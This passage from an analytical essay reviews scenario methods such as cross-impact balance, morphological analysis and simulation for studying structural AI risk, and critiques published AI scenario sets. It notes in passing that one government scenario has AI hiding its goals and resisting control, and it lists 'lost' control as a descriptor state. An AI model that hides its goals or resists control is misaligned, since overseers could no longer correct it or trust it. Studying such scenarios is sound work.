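Ross and colleagues avoid succession altogether, because they think it treats experts' scores as if they were measured rates of change. They start from one consistent scenario and ask what happens if something pushes its descriptors slightly out of place. Let x be the list of displacements and W the table of scores between the states in that scenario, scaled down so that disturbances die away. Then, apart from random noise,

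dx/dt = Wx − x.

The first term is the pressure from other descriptors, and the second pulls each descriptor back to its place. Economists use the same form to trace how a change in one industry spreads to others. With M = W − I, where I is the identity matrix, Ross and colleagues derive three main quantities:

- total influence, with all indirect chains included: Λ = (I − W)⁻ᵀ;
- the constant push ε that would move the descriptors by Δz over a time t₁: ε = [M⁻ᵀ(exp(Mᵀt₁) − I)]⁻¹ Δz;
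- the pressure on each descriptor at a time τ after the push begins: R(τ) = exp(Mᵀτ) ε.

The length of ε, which they call the perturbation budget, measures how strongly the system resists a particular transition.

They tested the formulas on the same energy matrix, which has five consistent scenarios. Two are locked into fossil fuels, two are intermediate and one reaches net zero. The move from net zero to one of the intermediate scenarios has a budget of 4.22, and the reverse move has a budget of 4.82, or 14 per cent more. Moves between net zero and the fossil scenarios have budgets between 9 and 10, while moves between near-duplicate scenarios have budgets of about 1.6. During a move away from net zero, pressure on energy security first rises and then reverses, because a feedback loop counteracts the original push. A government monitoring the transition could mistake such a reversal for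 failure.

Adding random noise to the scores hardly changed the average budget. But the formulas are accurate only for small displacements, and the move with a budget of 4.22 changes 13 of the 15 descriptors. When Ross and colleagues recalculated the longest moves in two stages, the budgets rose by 4 to 21 per cent, and in one pair the direction that had the smaller budget now had the larger one. A difference of 14 per cent between two directions is therefore weak evidence of lock-in.

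In the invented box, competition influences politics only indirectly, through work, revenue and culture. Added up over all chains, this influence is 5.4 if the analyst scales W to a maximum growth factor (its largest eigenvalue) of 0.9, as Ross and colleagues do. With a factor of 0.5, it is 0.29. Because such figures depend on the scaling, Ross and colleagues treat them as relative.

Analysts also need to check the direction of influence. The T in the formulas swaps rows and columns. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the transpose of the response implied by their starting equation, and keep it because it follows the earlier economic work. In the invented box, the starting equation gives competition an influence of 5.4 on politics. Reading the entries of Λ as Ross and colleagues do reverses this, so that competition has no influence on politics and politics has an influence of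 5.4 on competition, even though nothing in the box can affect competition. Ross and colleagues also name energy security as the strongest lever in one of the fossil scenarios, based on a figure that, under the starting equation, measures how strongly the other descriptors affect energy security.

Changes that make no difference in ordinary CIB can also alter these results. For example, scoring the influence of intense competition on work as 0 and +4 instead of −2 and +2 would double the entry in W from 2 to 4. It therefore matters much more here that scores add up to zero, which is only a recommendation in ordinary CIB.

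### Lock-in, thresholds and different speeds

| Extension | Lock-in | Thresholds | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession by chance | Long stays in one scenario | No | No, every step counts equally |
| New matrix after a threshold | Yes | Yes | Only between periods |
| One matrix per time span | No, nothing carries over | Only at fixed dates | Delayed influences |
| Limited steps, shocks and regimes | Yes, if regimes can switch | Yes, if regimes can switch | No, one limit for all descriptors |
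| Push-and-response formulas | Resistance to a given move | No, doubling a push doubles its effect | Order of responses only |

The methods are weakest at describing the speed of change. Firms can replace staff within months, a tax system may take years to change, and culture may take a generation. Ross and colleagues criticise succession for putting all descriptors on the same timescale. However, their own equation pulls every descriptor back at the same rate, so any differences in speed come from the influences between descriptors. The slowest response in their net-zero scenario takes ten units of model time, which follows from their choice of scaling factor, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. These units have no set length in years. Ross and colleagues suggest asking the experts how long the fastest descriptor would take to react, which would set the scale but leave the relative speeds unchanged.

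A more direct remedy would be to ask the experts how often each descriptor can change. Suppose each period lasts five years. Competition, work and revenue can change every period, politics every second period and culture every fourth. If competition starts out intense and every other descriptor starts in its first state, work changes after 5 years, revenue after 10, and politics and culture after 20. For ten years, the state gets its revenue from AI capital but still responds to its citizens, who could vote for safeguards. If politics could change every period, this window would last only five years. The remedy adds only one judgement per descriptor to the 80 entries in the matrix, but the length of the window depends on those judgements.

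### Where only a simulation will do

CIB is unsuitable when the answer depends on amounts. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of a state's revenue, and this share shrinks by 3 per cent of its value each year. It falls below half of revenue after 16 years, or after 8 if it shrinks by 6 per cent a year. A constitutional reform that takes 12 years would arrive in time in the first case and too late in the second. In the invented box, both cases are the same move from "mainly wage taxes" to "mainly AI capital".

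Gradual accumulation raises the same difficulty. The owners of AI firms might reinvest their profits for decades before their wealth gave them much political power, and a descriptor with two states would show none of this growth until it switched states. A simulation could track their wealth year by year. It could also represent many firms or voters who respond differently, whereas a descriptor gives the whole society one state.

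Energy researchers often combine CIB with a numerical model, using CIB to choose the social conditions under which they run the model. *Linking qualitative scenarios with quantitative energy models* (Prehofer, Kosow and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers generally do not examine how well this combines qualitative and quantitative knowledge. For AI, a group could take the consistent scenarios and the most plausible paths between them, then simulate wages, profits and tax revenue along each path. The model would still need a figure for how quickly a government becomes less responsive as its revenue shifts to AI capital. The history of oil-funded states might suggest a rough range, and the group could then report how fast responsiveness would have to decline for a 12-year reform to come too late.

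## Do these methods suit risks that grow out of the economy, politics and culture together?

A simulation can cover only the futures that analysts choose for it. The main claim for morphological analysis and CIB is that they improve this choice. A program that checks every configuration treats the ones people find vivid or familiar the same as the rest, so the final scenarios should depend less on a few well-known stories. This would help the study of structural risk more than most subjects, because the well-known stories about AI mostly concern races, takeovers and misuse.

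### Does enumeration escape the familiar stories?

The most direct argument for these methods comes from climate research. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2014) compares CIB with Intuitive Logics, the traditional approach in which a group discusses the main driving forces and builds storylines around them. Climate models need estimates of future emissions, which come from scenarios of how society will develop. If a group settled the logic of those scenarios subjectively, the climate projections also depend on subjective judgment. Lloyd and Schweizer distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and conclude that CIB is more objective than the traditional approaches.

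Part of the advantage over a workshop conversation is that anyone can inspect a published matrix, and two people who run it with the same rules will get the same list of scenarios. But this applies only to the steps after a panel has chosen its descriptors and scores.

Lloyd and Schweizer also discuss an argument, made in defence of Intuitive Logics, that objectivity is unsuitable for the future. They conclude that objectivity is suitable for climate assessments, because the climate system exists independently of us and responds to what we do. This reason applies only partly to AI, because societies, unlike the atmosphere, also react to what people expect of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A widely read set of AI scenarios could likewise encourage a race or a protest movement.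 Publishing the scores would still be useful, but they could not describe a future independent of what people believe about it.

A method can also be objective without producing more varied futures, and there is less evidence on variety. One piece of evidence is the CIB test that found carbon-heavy futures missing from the climate panel's scenarios. Another comes from a newer kind of enumeration. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that searches for chains of events. The analyst describes the starting position, the possible actions and the drivers, and the program returns one story for each outcome it can reach within a set number of events. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood.

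In one case study, six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace. This gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, compared with four in a two-by-two grid. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, the program reached eight outcomes with at least one war. Five pairs were at war in at least one of these outcomes, including all three that fought in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

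Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. However, an informed person would not have picked at random, because these three were already among the world's best-known hostile pairs. The result suggests that the program gives sensible answers, but is weaker evidence that it finds futures people overlook. Abdelwahed and colleagues published the result after the wars, presented the comparison as an illustration, and had no workshop-made set to compare with the program's.

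Discussion-based methods can improve too. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) adapted Intuitive Logics so that risk assessors would expect surprises, and report that this worked in a controlled experiment. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in which two groups get the same briefing, one builds a morphological box, the other writes stories, and judges compare the results.

Still, the published AI scenarios allow a rough check. Structural risk comes from how changes combine, so a good set of scenarios should include many different pairs of states. In the 2026 scenarios from the Government Office for Science, if scores of 1 or 2 count as low and scores of 4 or 5 count as high, six descriptors can form 60 pairs of extremes. The five scenarios contain 34 of these pairs, while six carefully chosen scenarios could contain all 60.

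Some of the 26 missing pairs are implausible, such as little adoption with heavy job losses. But high capability with high security is also missing. In the British set's only scenario where AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, the familiar story plays out, and AI hides its goals and resists control. *Transformation Economy*, in which AI is secure but of middling capability, comes fairly close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the set has no similar scenario for the most capable AI.

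### What the published boxes contain

That gap supports the main objection to the salience claim. A program treats all configurations alike, but people choose the descriptors, the states and the few futures that readers finally see. Their biases may simply move to those choices. The objection is easy to check for AI, because the teams published their descriptors. This table leaves out the purely technical ones:

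| Box | Economy | Politics | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, 14 descriptors | Spread of AI; type of organisation that builds it; corporate governance | Type of competition; leading region; international governance | None |
| British set of 2023, 5 descriptors | Access; use | Global cooperation; public consultation (inside "use") | Public opinion (inside "use") |
| British set of 2026, 6 descriptors | Access; adoption; labour displacement | Global cooperation | Public trust (inside "adoption") |
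| Centre for Future Generations, 9 descriptors | Office agents; a clear front-runner; open-weight models | US lead over China; US–China race; multilateral agreement | None |

Politics in these morphological boxes mainly means relations between countries. None of them has a separate descriptor for how a government treats its own citizens, where it gets its revenue, or who makes the culture, and only the 2026 British set has one for jobs. With these descriptors, the teams could not have found the chain from lost wages to weaker democracy, however carefully they examined their configurations.

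The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its uncertainties "do not explicitly focus on societal impacts" and suggests that policymakers add issues such as inequality, loneliness and job quality. Some of these appear as details in the stories. In *Slow Burn*, for instance, populist parties campaign against AI, and many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and romance. Readers may associate this reliance on AI companions with slow progress, although it could equally accompany fast progress.

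The Office also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads to significant government intervention. But its scenarios exclude intervention by the British government, which removes one of the main ways citizens could change the outcome.

The Centre for Future Generations dropped several social factors from its original list. These included a global recession, a widespread belief that AI is conscious, a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, and a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to stop AI progress completely. Elections now appear only in its definition of large-scale misuse, which includes AI persuasion that changes election results by more than 3 per cent. If ordinary use of AI gradually shifted opinion by the same amount and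 nobody intended it, the shift would not appear in the morphological box.

In the Kilian study's morphological box, a configuration can have structural risk as its main danger without including any of the economic or political changes that would cause it.

The choice of experts probably explains some of these gaps. The Centre for Future Generations looked for specialists in areas such as AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security and biotechnology risks. People with this knowledge naturally think of races and misuse, while a historian of taxation or a sociologist of work might have started with other risks. The Centre acknowledges that its group may have under-represented some perspectives.

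### Why a filter for independence removes the risk

The Centre's reasons for dropping factors were mostly about how one factor influences another. It reasoned that a public backlash would make an international agreement more likely, and that a recession would make AI harder to fund and so delay automated research. A disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan would make a US–China race more likely. Job losses would depend on how autonomous AI becomes. A cross-impact matrix consists of judgements like these, but the Centre used them to justify removing the factors.

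The invented box of competition, work, revenue, politics and culture shows how much such a filter can remove. The largest group of descriptors in it with no direct influence on one another is competition, revenue and culture. Keeping only these would remove all six influences, because each one starts or ends at work or politics. The matrix would contain only zeros, so all eight remaining configurations would be consistent. The box would no longer show whether people have jobs or whether the government listens to them. A stricter filter that also excluded indirect influences would leave a single descriptor.

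The filter keeps the box small and can prevent two descriptors from measuring the same thing. But descriptors can be defined separately and still strongly affect each other. The British set of 2026, for example, has separate descriptors for adoption and labour displacement, although more adoption may cause more displacement. A group can test a pair of descriptors by asking whether any combination of their states contradicts the definitions. If none does, both can stay, and the influence between them belongs in the matrix.

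### Where the missing descriptors could come from

Critics of gradual scenarios have described several of the missing factors. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse, so society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. History suggests there would be more resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The paper adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation.

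Three of the paper's mechanisms translate readily into descriptors. The first is interpretation, since whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI really caused them. The second is mobilisation, which could produce opposing camps of people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has harmed. The third is close relationships. The paper cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, and argues that some people may become loyal to AI companions while others resent them as a threat to their freedom.

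Lock-in and differences between countries have to be handled in other ways. Lock-in describes how hard it is to leave a state, so it belongs in the scores or in rules that change them. Differences between countries are hard to represent because a descriptor has only one state at a time. For example, the European Union might protect workers while the United States does not, and a single worldwide descriptor could not show both. Separate matrices for two or three regions would avoid this.

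The paper acknowledges that it does not turn its mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. Morphological analysis and CIB could provide one, but the panel would still have to judge how strong each mechanism is. The historical examples give only limited guidance. The machine-breakers' direct impact, for instance, was often short-lived. Automation might also provoke resistance that slows it, after which people lose interest, starting the cycle again. The analysts should report such a cycle alongside the consistent scenarios.

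*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes starting from society instead of AI. It uses the example of an imagined atomic bomb developed in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and while extremist movements were gaining power. The rest of the century might then have gone very differently. The paper therefore recommends that analysts build one set of scenarios for AI and another for its surroundings, then "inject" the first into the second. In a worked example, AI that finds links between research fields speeds up collaboration in a university that encourages it, but does little in one that keeps its departments apart.

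This approach draws attention to events that AI does not cause. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would happen if a major AI breakthrough came during a global economic crisis, a factor that the Centre for Future Generations dropped. A government short of money might come to depend on AI revenue much faster.

Joining finished scenarios has drawbacks, though. Five AI scenarios and five social ones make 25 combinations, and each needs its own story. Virmajoki and Laakkonen want to capture how AI and society influence each other, but analysts who write the two sets separately can consider this only at the end. Analysts could consider it from the start if they put the AI and social descriptors in a single box and scored the influences in each direction.

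### Consistent does not mean probable

Even with better descriptors, the methods would not show which futures are likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios or comparing their importance, which makes it hard to use scenarios to set priorities. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it. Without them, readers may treat a scenario's consistency as a sign that it is likely.

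A small calculation shows the mistake. The invented box has two consistent scenarios and 30 other configurations. Suppose that in a given year society is five times as likely to be in each consistent scenario as in each of the others. The chance that it is in either consistent scenario is

(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 30) = 25 per cent.

Each consistent scenario would have to be 15 times as likely as each of the other configurations for there to be an even chance that one of the consistent scenarios occurs. In Weimer-Jehle's example, which has two consistent scenarios among 243 configurations, each would have to be about 120 times as likely. Real probabilities would be much less uniform, and many configurations may be almost impossible, but a consistency check doesn't provide these probabilities.

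A future rated inconsistent can still occur if it is a temporary stage, if someone actively maintains it, or if the panel scored an influence wrongly. Before the Civil War, for example, American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, although connected lines had good reason to use the same one. A consistent scenario may also be very unlikely because no plausible path leads to it from the present.

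Another problem is that a search cannot find a possibility that is missing from the box. Abdelwahed and colleagues also used their program to study how disruption at the Panama Canal would affect shipping routes. During the recent drought, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so the program sent the ships through the Strait of Magellan instead.

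The program also missed the European factories that stopped production in January 2024 after ships began avoiding the Red Sea. The model allowed a factory to stop only after six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock), but the program limited stories to five events. Structural harm also builds up through many small steps, so a limit on story length could unintentionally exclude it.

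A "none of the above" state, which Ritchey's software sometimes requires, doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can score the effects of something they haven't thought of.

### A study designed for structural risk

A study designed to address these problems might start with the twelve descriptors below, each with three states. The last column shows whether any of the published AI boxes has a separate descriptor for the same factor.

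| Domain | Descriptor | States | In an AI box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Capability | Beats people at few, most or nearly all mental tasks | Yes |
| AI | Control | Reliable; patchy; lost | Yes |
| AI | Ownership | A few firms; many firms; governments | Yes |
| Economy | Human work | Mostly needed; partly replaced; mostly replaced | Yes |
| Economy | State revenue | Mainly people's earnings; mainly AI capital; mainly other sources | No |
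| Economy | World economy | Growth; stagnation; crisis | No |
| Politics | Government responsiveness | To most citizens; to some groups; to very few | No |
| Politics | Organised action on AI | Little; mainly opposition; rival camps | No |
| Politics | Relations between major powers | Cooperation; rivalry; war | Yes |
| Culture | Makers of culture | Mostly people; mixed; mostly AI | No |
| Culture | AI in close relationships | Rare; common and welcome; common and resented | No |
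| Culture | Dominant view of AI | Benefit; threat; deeply divided | No |

This box defines 3¹² = 531,441 configurations and requires 1,188 scores, which would take about 20 hours at a minute each. The domestic descriptors should refer to one named country. The group can then repeat the exercise for a country with different institutions.

The study needs two panels with no members or advisers in common. Each should include economists, political scientists and people who study culture, and one should include critics of the gradual scenarios. Before seeing the table, each panel lists the factors it considers important. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many factors both panels missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one panel lists 20 factors, the other lists 18, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18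 / 12 = 30. The panels have named 26 of these, so about four are missing. The true total is probably higher, because both panels will tend to think of the same prominent factors.

Each panel should also list a few events that it would find surprising and check whether the box can represent them. The panels then score the matrix without seeing each other's work.

The team should publish both matrices, give the reason for each score, and mark every zero that means "don't know". It should also list every excluded pair and say whether it excluded the pair because of logic, evidence, values or relevance to policy. Readers could then restore the pairs that the team removed only because they seemed less useful.

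The most important sensitivity test for structural risk is to set all influences between AI, the economy, politics and culture to zero, while keeping those within each domain. In the invented box, competition, work and revenue make up the economy. With every influence in place, only one consistent scenario has intense competition, and its government is unresponsive. Without the influences between domains, four consistent scenarios have intense competition, and two of them have a responsive government. Interactions between domains therefore rule out a responsive government when competition is intense. If a harmful future were still the only consistent one without those interactions, the harm would come from a single domain.

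The team should also remove each descriptor in turn, change the spacing of the scale, and compare the two panels' results. Random shocks are worth adding because conventional panels can neglect the probability of extreme events, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* points out.

The team should fix its rule for selecting the final futures before it calculates any scenarios. It could choose the smallest set that shows every permitted pair of states among human work, state revenue, government responsiveness and makers of culture. These four descriptors have 54 such pairs, and nine futures can show them all if none is impossible. If several sets qualify, the team prefers futures that are consistent in both panels' matrices, then those consistent in one, and breaks ties by lot. Some pairs will appear only in inconsistent futures. The team should include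 these futures and label them as unstable, because they may describe the years in which a government could still change course.

The study could test the salience claim at the same time. The organisers would randomly assign some participants to write nine futures in an ordinary workshop, using the same briefing. Judges who do not know which group wrote which future could then look for plausible and important futures that only one group found. If few of these came from the box, it would have added little despite requiring 1,188 scores. Comparing the number of pairs would be unfair, since the selection rule is designed to maximise it.
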